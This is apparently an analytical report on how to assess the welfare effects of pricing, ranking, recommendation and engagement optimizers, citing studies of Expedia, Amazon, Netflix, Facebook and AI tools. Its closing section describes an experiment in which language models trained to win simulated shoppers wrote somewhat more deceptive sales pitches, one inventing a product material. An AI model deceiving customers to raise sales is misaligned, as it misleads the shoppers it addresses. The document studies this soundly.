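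Renters sued separately, and in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). This equals about three and a half months of extra markups, at the estimated $105 million a month. But settlements also reflect each side's chances at trial, so they are a poor measure of what renters lost.

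The limits on RealPage's data offer a chance to measure the effect of sharing it. If private data from competitors helped keep rents high, users' rents should now fall more in neighborhoods where the software was common than in similar neighborhoods where it was rare. Doane and colleagues predict the opposite, arguing that a landlord who can see competitors' vacancies competes harder for tenants. But the settlement changed several features of the software at once, so this comparison would measure their combined effect.

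## Assessing rankings and recommendations

A platform that controls the order of products can steer people toward the items that earn it the most, and sellers may change their prices in response to a new ranking. Revenue added by an optimizer that only ranks products can still look like a gain from better matches between buyers and products, because the optimizer itself doesn't change prices.

### Why position matters

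In 2013 the travel site Expedia released data on several hundred thousand hotel searches for a contest to improve its recommendations. For about a third of the searches, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order, so better hotels were no more likely to be near the top. Researchers can use these searches to measure the effect of position itself.

*A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2024) compares Expedia hotels with similar prices, stars and reviews. In Expedia's usual order, each step down the page was associated with about 12% lower odds that a shopper would book that hotel rather than another on the list. In random order, the drop was only about 8%. The gap reflects differences in quality, so an assessor who used only the usual order would overestimate the effect of position by more than half.

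Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, finds in the same data that the effect arises both because looking further down the page takes effort and because shoppers trust the order. Hotels near the top of Expedia's usual list tend to have better locations, which shoppers can't fully judge until they click, so it makes sense to start at the top. Shoppers who got a random order didn't know it was random and presumably trusted it just as much. A platform could exploit this trust by promoting whatever pays best, and a short experiment would end before shoppers noticed.

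A ranking can both help shoppers and raise revenue. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) finds that cheap and appealing items gain the most sales from a better position. Promoting them increases purchases and consumer surplus, but may lower revenue. A ranking that maximizes purchases therefore tends to be good for shoppers. The study's proposed rankings also earn more revenue than the platform's own. An assessor should find out whether a company trains its ranking to maximize purchases, revenue or commissions.

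According to *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings*, a ranking that maximizes consumer surplus promotes "diamonds in the rough", products that are much better than they look before a shopper clicks on them. These are the opposite of the glossy products described earlier. An optimizer trained only on clicks would tend to pass over them, because few people click on products that look dull.

### What counts as a biased ranking

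Each ordering of a list produces some consumer surplus and some seller surplus, which includes the platform's share of sales. Reimers and Waldfogel draw a frontier through the combinations that maximize a weighted sum of the two for some choice of weights. A ranking is biased if it favors certain products and this leaves the outcome below the frontier. A different order could then make shoppers better off without hurting sellers as a group, or the reverse.

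In their model, the platform ranks products by a score:

score = w × ln(price) + v × appeal + f × (1 if the platform favors the product, 0 if not)

Appeal is what a product is worth to a typical shopper, net of price and ignoring its position in the ranking. If w and f are zero, the most appealing products come first, which is best for shoppers. If w equals v and f is zero, the order comes very close to maximizing sellers' revenue. If f is not zero, the ranking is biased.

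Suppose a page lists items A, B and C, which each sell for $20 and cost nothing to supply. The platform keeps 10% of the price of A and B but 40% of the price of C. In the logit model, let exp(V) be 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C when each is at the top of the page, and 1 for buying nothing. Each step down the page halves an item's figure. With A first, B second and C third, the figures are 4, 1 and 0.25. With the 1 for buying nothing, they total 6.25, so 64% of shoppers buy A. The table shows what happens with 900 shoppers if the platform moves C to the top.

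| | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of A | 576 | 400 |
| Buyers of B | 144 | 100 |
| Buyers of C | 36 | 200 |
| Platform's revenue | $1,728 | $2,600 |
| Sellers' revenue after commission | $13,392 | $11,400 |
| Consumer surplus | $8,247 | $6,768 |

The platform's revenue rises by 50%, or $872. Sellers lose $1,992 and shoppers lose about $1,480, so total surplus falls by about $2,600. The estimate of shoppers' loss uses the log-sum formula with a price sensitivity of 0.2 and treats a lower position as a real burden on shoppers, such as the effort of scrolling. The platform could raise its revenue further, to $2,700, by listing the items in the order C, B, A, because A is C's strongest rival and fewer people would buy A from the bottom of the page.

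In this example the order A, B, C is best for both shoppers and sellers because the prices are equal. When prices differ, an unbiased ranking can still be bad for shoppers. For example, a platform that promotes expensive items because they raise sellers' total revenue stays on the frontier. The definition also relies on willingness to pay, so it would not flag a ranking that promotes items people overvalue. Bias in this sense is also common in ordinary retail. Reimers and Waldfogel note that grocers and drugstores display their own brands prominently and few people object, although a large platform with little competition has more freedom to do this at shoppers' expense.

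### Two tests for bias

One test, which Reimers and Waldfogel call *conditioning on observables*, compares the positions of products with similar visible characteristics. If a platform's own products rank higher than similar ones from other sellers, the test indicates bias. But the platform's products may be better in ways the researcher can't see.

The *outcome-based* test compares the sales of products in the same position. If an Amazon book and another publisher's book are both fifth on a list at the same price, and Amazon's sells half as many copies, then Amazon seems to have held its own book to a lower standard. The researcher doesn't need to know why people like either book, because sales reflect each book's appeal. The test assumes that a better position helps both kinds of product equally.

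Reimers and Waldfogel compared the tests on simulated data in which they knew the true bias. The outcome-based test gave the right answer 98% of the time, and conditioning on observables did so 78% of the time. When there was no bias, conditioning on observables correctly found none only 13% of the time. The simulation deliberately included a hidden trait that affected sales and was often more common or rarer among the platform's products than among others. Conditioning on observables is weakest under those conditions.

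They then applied both tests to real data.

| Data | Group they tested for bias | Conditioning on observables | Outcome-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's daily Kindle deals, 2022 | Amazon's own books | Favored: rank numbers 24% lower than for similar books | Favored: 50% fewer sales than other books in the same position |
| Expedia hotel searches, 2012–13 | Chain hotels | Disfavored by about 0.6 positions | Disfavored by about 2 positions |
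| Spotify's New Music Friday playlists, 2017 | Songs from major labels | Favored by 1.2 positions | Disfavored by 4.2 positions |

Expedia owns no hotels, so chains are only a convenient group for trying out the method. Bias toward major labels is more plausible at Spotify because the labels owned large stakes in the company. The two tests give opposite results about the direction of bias there. Major-label songs ranked higher than songs with similar characteristics, but they also got 44% more streams than other songs in the same position. One explanation is that major-label songs had appeal that the recorded characteristics missed and that Spotify's ranking only partly reflected. However, the streaming data cover only each country's daily top 200 songs, so the researchers had to assume a stream count for most songs on the playlists.

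Each day Amazon promotes about 50 discounted ebooks in a ranked list. Its own books averaged position 17.5, compared with 26.5 for the rest, although they sold less than half as many copies. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the effect of position from titles that appeared on the list more than once. In their model, an unbiased ranking would put Amazon's books at 41.1 on average, and the actual ranking reduces consumer surplus by 3.3% and revenue by 5.3%. At Expedia, the losses from bias are well under 1%.

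These figures could be wrong because a data company estimates the book sales from Amazon's bestseller ranks. Nearly all of Amazon's own titles are also available through its Kindle Unlimited subscription, and the data may not separate borrowing from buying. Reimers and Waldfogel present their welfare results mainly to illustrate the method.

Conditioning on observables requires only positions, prices and product characteristics, which anyone can collect from a website. The outcome-based test requires sales figures, which platforms rarely publish, but few product characteristics. Estimating the loss of surplus requires all of these plus the effect of position, ideally measured using random rankings. A regulator could demand such data from a platform, and independent researchers might get it through the EU access rules described earlier.

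### Amazon's own brands

Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay used a browser extension to record what volunteers saw when they searched on Amazon. In a 2023 paper, they reported that Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, ranked higher than similar products from other sellers. This is good evidence that Amazon's brands get better positions than their visible characteristics explain.

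This result is weaker evidence that shoppers lose, because the researchers could control only for factors recorded in their data. Shoppers may like Amazon's brands for other reasons, such as confidence that returns will be easy. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a study by Lee and Musolff that found that Amazon probably favors its own offers but that consumers find those offers appealing.

In September 2023 the EU named Amazon a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act, which forbids large platforms from favoring their own products in rankings. Waldfogel found that Amazon's brands then dropped by about ten positions in its search results. The timing suggests that Amazon had been giving its brands a boost it expected to have trouble defending. To find out whether shoppers gained, a researcher would need to know what they bought instead and how well it suited them.

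### What Netflix's recommendations add

It is hard for a platform to tell how much value its recommendations add. Netflix, for example, recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers, and many of them would have watched the same thriller anyway. In the June 2026 version of their study, Zielnicki and colleagues separate the effect of a recommendation from the appeal of the title. In their model, a person's chance of watching a title depends on how well it fits what they have watched before, plus a boost if Netflix recommends it. The size of the boost depends on the title and on whether it appears in the large banner, among the first 25 titles or among the first 100.

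Netflix's system varies its recommendations partly at random in order to learn, and the researchers use this variation to estimate the boost. Two people with the same viewing history may see different titles, and the difference in what they watch shows the effect of the recommendation. This works only if the researchers account for everything the system knows about each viewer. They got similar estimates from an experiment that changed how often certain kinds of titles appeared, which makes a serious error less likely.

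The table shows how engagement (here, the chance that a subscriber watches something on a given day) would change if Netflix replaced its current system.

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, a standard method of personalizing that was state of the art around 2015 | −4% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger, because subscribers would come to trust the recommendations less.

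Recommending a title to an average Netflix subscriber roughly triples the chance that they watch it. But Netflix targets its recommendations, and people who get one are far more likely to watch the title than average subscribers who don't. About 51% of this gap exists because the people Netflix picks were already more interested in the title, 42% because they respond more strongly to the recommendation, and 7% because of the basic effect of showing a title to anyone.

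That last figure depends partly on how the model works. For a given title and location, everyone gets the same boost, and in a logit the same boost adds more to the chance of someone who is already interested. For example, a boost that triples the odds raises a 1% chance to about 3%, but a 10% chance to 25%. In the model, interested people would therefore respond more strongly even if Netflix had no special ability to spot who can be persuaded.

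Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without Netflix's data. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), written by largely the same group, reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users. Better recommendations increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones. This supports the model's finding that moderately popular titles benefit most from targeting.

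None of these results measures what viewers gained. Engagement, like revenue, doesn't capture the gain from watching a great film instead of a mediocre one. It can also rise while viewers are worse off, as when autoplay keeps someone watching who had meant to go to bed. This problem is more serious for feeds that people regret using. Zielnicki and colleagues suggest that better retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but note that the welfare implications depend on why people watch more. Retention is also an imperfect measure because many people keep paying for subscriptions they have stopped thinking about, as the card-replacement study showed.

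### When a common ranking is nearly as good

Personalization can create large matching gains only if people want different things. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) works out how different their tastes have to be. In its model, an item's value to a person combines quality, which everyone agrees on, with personal taste. Let ρ be the weight on personal taste and 1 − ρ the weight on quality. With a very large number of items, one version of the model gives these gains over having no ranking:

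- common ranking by quality: 1 − ρ
- perfect personalization: √((1 − ρ)² + ρ²)

If ρ is 0.2, the common ranking gives 0.80 and personalization gives 0.82, only 3% more. If ρ is 0.5, personalization adds 41%. If ρ is 0.8, the gain from perfect personalization is four times the gain from the common ranking. Another version assumes that quality and taste follow an exponential distribution, in which exceptional items are more common. In that version, personalization adds almost nothing until ρ exceeds one half, and then its benefit grows steadily.

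Netflix viewers' tastes seem to differ a lot. The current system raises engagement 16 percentage points above random recommendations, while showing everyone the same popular titles raises it only 4. But most people shopping for batteries or printer paper want the same thing at a low price. If a company says that personalized rankings of such products greatly increased its revenue, better matching is an unlikely explanation, and an assessor should check whether the optimizer is steering people toward products with higher margins.

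### When sellers change their prices

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large experiment at an online retailer, which Zielnicki and colleagues identify as the furniture seller Wayfair. The retailer randomly gave some shoppers personalized rankings and others a common ranking based on bestsellers. Those with personalized rankings looked at more products and bought more. Donnelly and colleagues then used a model of how people search to infer the algorithm's objective. They found that it gave some weight to profitability but still substantially increased consumer surplus. They suggest that a retailer may avoid steering shoppers too strongly because it wants them to return.

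Kaye comes to the opposite conclusion about hotels. He used Expedia's data to model how shoppers search, how Expedia ranks hotels, and how hotels set prices. He then trained four new ranking systems on the searches with randomly ordered results, each with more data than the last. He simulated their effects in Expedia's largest market, first with prices fixed and then with hotels free to change them. The table shows changes from Expedia's existing ranking, with consumer surplus as a percentage of booking revenue.

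| Data the new ranking uses | Consumer surplus, prices fixed | Consumer surplus, hotels reprice | Hotel profits, hotels reprice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel features only | +4.8% | −1.5% | +4.7% |
| Plus search details, such as length of stay | +5.4% | −3.4% | +4.8% |
| Plus the shopper's location and time of search | +4.5% | −3.6% | +4.9% |
| Plus past purchases | +2.3% | −5.0% | +4.9% |

Kaye agrees with Donnelly and colleagues that better rankings help shoppers when prices are fixed. The gain becomes a loss only when hotels raise their prices. Under the most personalized ranking, shoppers lose nearly twice as much as hotels gain, and bookings fall by 4.5%.

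In Kaye's example, an Elvis-themed hotel charges $120 a night to attract ordinary travelers when all kinds of travelers see it. If the platform shows it mainly to Elvis fans, it can charge $160. Everyone who books pays the higher price, so this is not personalized pricing, although it has a similar cause.

A ranking also affects how much a seller gains by cutting its price. In his slides, Kaye points out that a lower price can move a hotel up the page, and that some ranking systems reward price cuts more than others. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* concludes that if each shopper's list follows that shopper's own tastes, a price cut does less to improve a product's position, so sellers' pricing algorithms may settle on higher prices.

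Kaye's figures suggest that most of the harm from higher prices comes from replacing Expedia's ranking with any of the new ones, although he blames personalization for the loss. Repricing lowers consumer surplus by 6.3 percentage points under the ranking that uses no data about shoppers, and by 7.3 points under the most personalized one. Hotel profits also rise almost as much without personal data as with it. Hotels may raise prices because the new rankings reward low prices less than Expedia's does. If so, a platform could personalize its rankings and avoid much of the harm by giving more weight to price, which Kaye plans to study.

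The estimated benefits of personal data may also be too low. Even with prices fixed, the estimated gain shrinks as the ranking uses more information about the shopper. Kaye suspects this is because his demand model leaves out some of the information the rankings use, such as past purchases, and so misses some of the improvement in matching. The study is a working paper on a single market, with data from 2012 and 2013, and it does not yet account for changes in how much shoppers trust the new rankings. Given these limits, the direction of the price effect is more credible than its size.

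When Amazon's own brands dropped in its search results in 2023, their prices did not change relative to those of other products. This suggests that a large change in ranking need not affect prices, although it provides little evidence about independent sellers. By contrast, according to the Marketing Science Institute's summary *Does Regulating Platform Recommendation Algorithms Help Sellers and Buyers?*, regulation of Amazon's algorithm in the UK increased price competition, mainly in niche markets with lower-rated products. Variety, purchases and average product ratings all fell.

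An experiment like the retailer's can't detect these responses, because shoppers in both groups buy from the same sellers at the same prices. If personalization leads sellers to charge more, both groups pay more, and the comparison shows only the better matching. To measure the full effect on hotel guests, Expedia would have to introduce the new ranking in randomly chosen cities and keep the old one in others, then wait long enough for hotels to adjust their prices.

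## Assessing free services that optimize for attention

Social networks, video sites and many other services charge users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers:

revenue = users × hours per user × ads per hour × revenue per ad

An optimizer that picks posts or videos usually tries to increase the hours users spend on the service. The demand models described earlier can't show whether users gain, because they require data on how people respond to different prices, and here the price is always zero.

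Users of free services give up time and attention, but time is a poor substitute for a price. As in the Netflix estimates of engagement, people can spend longer on a service without being better off.

### Paying people to give a service up

Economists can measure the consumer surplus from a free service by offering people money to go without it. *Willingness to accept* is the least a person would take to give something up. It tends to be higher than willingness to pay for the same thing, partly because people can't pay more than they have.

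In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) offered 53,083 Facebook users random amounts from $5 to $100 to leave the site for a month. Anyone who refused would get nothing, while a few of those who accepted would later receive the offer for real. Suppose a month of Facebook is worth $40 to someone. Refusing $50 would give up a chance to gain $10, and accepting $30 would risk a $10 loss. The offer is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that people do best by answering it truthfully, so the share who refuse each amount gives a demand curve.

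Even so, people don't always follow through. Meta, which owns Facebook, emailed real offers to 381 people who had said yes, but only 170 accepted and 113 stayed off Facebook for the month. Some probably missed the email, while others may have underestimated how much they would want to keep Facebook.

Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, also used offers with real stakes. They found that the average value to US users ranged from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook.

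### What AI tools are worth to their users

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked US adults who use tools like ChatGPT whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount from $1 to $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
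| US adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

(The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in two places.) The total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. A later update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

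The 2026 mean is 11 times the median. Half of users would give up every AI tool for about $11 a month, while 12% of those offered $500 refused it. The total therefore depends mostly on a minority who value AI very highly. If every user had the median value, the total would be about $16 billion, close to the $14.2 billion that the paper gives for worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. The paper's conclusion that consumers get most of the benefit therefore depends on how highly that minority values AI.

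The total also depends on the shape of the fitted curve and on where it stops. The published mean and median imply that about half of the $124.50 comes from the curve between $200 and $500, but the survey tested no amounts between those two. The researchers conservatively ignored any value above $500. Extending the same curve to $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200 and the total to about $280 billion, and without any cap the mean would be infinite. However, the curve implies that about 17% of users would refuse $500, while only 12% did. The rise in value per user between the two surveys is more certain than the $172 billion total, because both the mean and the median increased.

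The offers also appear to have been hypothetical, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this can bias the answers. Even a perfect estimate would measure only the value of having AI tools at all. To measure the value of a change to an optimizer, a company would have to make such offers to people with and without the change.

### What happens when people stop

Willingness to accept depends on what people expect to lose. Deactivation studies pay people to leave a service and measure how their lives change. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example from 2018. People who left Facebook for four weeks reported greater well-being and spent more time offline, but knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less after the study ended.

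Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after adjusting for the many outcomes tested. For comparison, the average psychological treatment improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

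People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The experiment therefore mainly compares these platforms with other apps, which may have similar optimizers. It also included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, so it excludes those who value the platforms most.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 active ChatGPT users willing to stop using AI for $40 a week and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and met more people in person. Their emotional state and working hours did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some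 said they had turned to friends or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The effect on loneliness is small and only moderately certain (p = 0.03), but it was still present two weeks after the experiment ended.

These results are hard to reconcile with the cash valuations. Someone who demands $50 to leave Facebook for a month, and then feels slightly better without it, may have been wrong about what Facebook does for them. Or they may value news and contact with friends enough to accept a slightly worse mood. An assessor should report both measures instead of treating either one as the true value.

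Small effects also don't prove that a platform does little harm. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) first circulated under a title stating that small experimental effects are compatible with large real-world ones. One reason is that someone who quits Facebook on their own still lives among friends who use it. The evidence is also limited because most studies use samples from the United States and Western Europe, according to CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment*.

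### Paying for a time limit

A *commitment device* restricts a person's own future choices. Someone who always used an app exactly as much as they planned would have no reason to pay for a device that limits their use, so demand for such devices is evidence of self-control problems.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers gave a random group an optional tool for setting daily time limits on their phone apps. 89% of the group used it, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

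The researchers also paid some participants to cut their social media use for three weeks. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used it 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Use is therefore partly habit, so an optimizer's lasting effect on engagement does not prove that users value the change.

Combining these results with an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The loss is less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. The estimate treats what people planned in advance as what they really want. Bernheim and Rangel's approach does not settle whether this is right, but people's willingness to pay for limits is a good reason to do it.

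The estimated loss is only $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 28 cents for each hour of unwanted use, because the model assumes that much of this time is only slightly less valuable than the alternatives. Across all American users, the loss adds up to about $20 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues compare this with estimates that single platforms create $50 billion to over $300 billion of consumer surplus a year, and point out that people can overuse something and still benefit from it. The experiment predates much of the growth of short videos, so the loss may now be larger.

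### When users would pay for everyone to leave

Those estimates of consumer surplus come from asking people to leave a platform while others stay. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also asked more than 1,000 US college students what they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to leave together for four weeks. The choices had real financial stakes.

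| Average for four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Needs to receive $55 | Needs to receive $47 |
| User leaves, and others are asked to leave too | Needs to receive $39 | Needs to receive $37 |
| Everyone leaves, current users' valuation | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves, valuation including nonusers | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

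To see how the same people can give such different answers, suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user. They would pay $24 to get it, so their present situation is worth −$24. They would need to be paid $55 to quit while everyone else stays, so that outcome is worth −$79. TikTok is worth $55 to them only because its popularity makes life worse for people without it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. Users who wished a platform could be turned off for everyone most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying on it.

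The size of the effect is uncertain. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform if everyone left, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some students may like the idea of a month's break together without wanting TikTok to disappear. College students may also feel more social pressure than older users.

The usual measure still works for estimating what one person would lose by leaving, but it can be badly wrong for a change that affects everyone, such as a new ranking that makes nonusers feel more left out. A holdout of scattered individuals would miss this harm, so an assessor would need to compare whole campuses or groups of friends. The estimates for AI tools also come from asking people about giving up AI while others keep using it, so they would miss any similar pressure to keep up with classmates or colleagues.

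### Why people can spend longer on a worse feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two conflicting sets of preferences, one impulsive and one forward-looking. It treats the forward-looking preferences as what the user really wants.

The user views items one at a time. While the user is interested, each item is worth *v*, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth *W*. After each item, interest continues with probability *q*. Once it ends, the user would like to leave and gets nothing from further items, but each item has a probability *p* of triggering an impulse to view one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness", as with potato chips. On average:

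- items viewed per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time when the user is interested and the second covers the time after the user loses interest. If the expected net value is negative, the user stops opening the app. Suppose each item is worth 20 cents to an interested user and takes up 10 cents' worth of the user's time.

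| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | $1.00 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | $1.50 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.833 | 15 | $0.50 |
| Even harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | $0 |

The second and third feeds both raise engagement by 50%, but one makes the user 50% better off and the other 50% worse off. A randomized test that measured only engagement could not distinguish them. An optimizer that could change only *p* would keep raising it until sessions reached 20 items, where a visit would be worth nothing to the user. Beyond that, the user would quit. This can happen even at a platform that wants its users to be happy, if it assumes that more time means more value.

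Higher engagement is not always a bad sign, because content that is harder to stop consuming may also be better. Another problem, besides content being hard to stop, is that a feed can hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to distinguish these cases. A platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the table, users of the third feed would say they had wanted to view 10 items, although they viewed 15. The platform could also check whether people are less satisfied after longer sessions, but this can mislead. In the third feed, *q* is larger than *p*, so the longest sessions still tend to be the most valuable, even though the feed is worth half as much as the original. The platform would do better to compare the survey answers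 of people randomly assigned to different feeds.

The number of visits can also help, because users in the model plan ahead when deciding whether to open the app. It is a warning sign if an optimizer makes sessions longer but visits less frequent. Real people also open apps out of habit or because of a notification, so steady visits are weaker evidence that users are benefiting.

The model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. In the third feed, 33% of the items viewed are unwanted, close to the 31% that Allcott and colleagues estimated for social media. But the model assumes these items are worth nothing, so it overstates the loss if people get some enjoyment from them.

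### Ranking by what users say they want

A platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want to see. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compares the two approaches for young adults. Feeds based on their stated preferences had less in common with the engagement-maximizing feed than a random ordering did. This suggests that the posts with the most engagement are often ones these users say they don't want. Both kinds of feed showed similar amounts of content from across the political spectrum, so ranking by stated preference did not put users in echo chambers.

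The study shows that the two rankings differ, which is a reason to test them against each other. It does not prove that people would be better off with the feeds they described. Someone may ask for serious news because it sounds admirable and then find it dull.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes collecting these preferences either through a survey of people's values or through sliders that users adjust to see more or less content reflecting each value. The sliders resemble a commitment device because people set them before any particular post tempts them.

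In a good test, a platform would give people both rankings for a month each, in random order. It would then ask which one they wanted for the next month and make real offers to find out how much they would have to be paid to switch. This would put a dollar value on the difference between the rankings, based on a choice people make after trying both and before they start scrolling.

### Ads as a price

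On a free service, showing more ads per hour is the closest thing to raising the price. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users from seeing ads in their main feed. In the survey described earlier, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared this group with ordinary users.

| | No ads | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| Median payment needed to leave for a month | $31.95 | $31.04 |
| Time spent on Facebook | Baseline | 9.4% lower |

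Ads clearly reduced the time people spent, but the 90-cent difference in value is not statistically significant. Anyone who measured value by time would have concluded that ads do substantial harm. The ads may instead have cut time that users didn't much value, or sent them to other sites that had something they wanted.

The result does not show that ads are harmless. Even with 53,083 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least $3.18 a month. Facebook's average monthly revenue per user was also $3.18 worldwide at the time, and about $16 in the United States and Canada. The harm to users from ads could therefore have been worth nearly as much as the worldwide average without the study detecting it. Many changes to a ranking would be worth less than $3 a month to users, so studies that use cash offers would often miss their effects too. Four of the seven authors worked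 for Meta, and a fifth did during the research.

The length of the experiment is a major strength. Half of the people surveyed had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, so the results include slow changes in habits that a test lasting a few weeks would miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a long-run experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, as evidence that short-run and long-run responses to ads can differ. In a long experiment, however, the people who dislike ads most may quit before the survey. That does not seem to have happened much here, since users who saw ads had been on Facebook slightly longer on average than users who did not.

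The holdout shows what a person gains from an ad-free feed on a service funded by ads shown to other users. If Facebook removed ads for everyone, it would have to charge users or spend less on the service, and small businesses that rely on its ads might lose customers. An experiment on 0.5% of users can't measure those effects.

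## Assessing AI sales assistants and shopping agents

Researchers could compare Facebook with and without ads because the ads are separate from the posts, but an AI sales assistant can put the ad and the advice in the same sentence. Suppose it writes, "This tent weighs only 2 kg, so you'll be glad of it on long climbs." Deleting the sentence would remove both the information (the weight) and the persuasion (the prediction). The next shopper may read something different about the same tent, so an assessor cannot correct and test a single page the way StubHub did with its fees. The assessor needs a large sample of conversations, which the retailer's chatbot experiment described earlier did not have.

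Who runs the software also matters. A seller or platform runs a *sales assistant*, such as Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, and profits when people buy. A *shopping agent*, such as Meta's Muse, acts for the buyer and may compare many stores. Muse can research products and buy them with the user's approval. The company behind a shopping agent may also earn commissions or sell ads, so the two categories can overlap.

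### Sales pitches trained on simulated shoppers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches that win customers, then measured whether the pitches became more deceptive. Each model received the description of an electronics product on Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph pitch, with instructions to encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

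Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the customers by playing 20 characters with different biographies. Each character read two pitches for the same product, gave its thoughts on them, and had to buy from one.

El and Zou tried two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained the model to imitate the pitch that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that had produced it. *Text feedback* also trained the model to predict the characters' thoughts, so it could learn which parts of a pitch had worked. They trained on 1,024 products and tested on 1,024 others. They used GPT-4o, a larger model, to judge whether each pitch was deceptive.

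| Model and training method | Choices won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before training | Deceptive pitches after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |

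The paper's best-known result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The table shows that these two figures come from different versions of Llama. The "sales" figure is the trained model's margin over an even split, in percentage points.

The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per 1,000. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two rounds it flagged the same number from the untrained and trained models, so the rise could be due to chance. El and Zou got a clearer result when they described the simulated customers by traits such as age and income. Text feedback then raised Llama's share of deceptive pitches from 2.4% to 3.6%, with an increase in every round, although the instruction to stay truthful had not changed.

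Deception explains little of the extra sales. After training with text feedback, Llama won 5.9 points more than an even split, while its share of deceptive pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, most of the gain would have come from something GPT-4o did not flag as deceptive, such as clearer writing or vague praise. In one example, the untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of. One trained version praised its "high-quality materials", and the other called it silicone, which the product description did not say. Training also made Qwen more deceptive while adding almost no sales.

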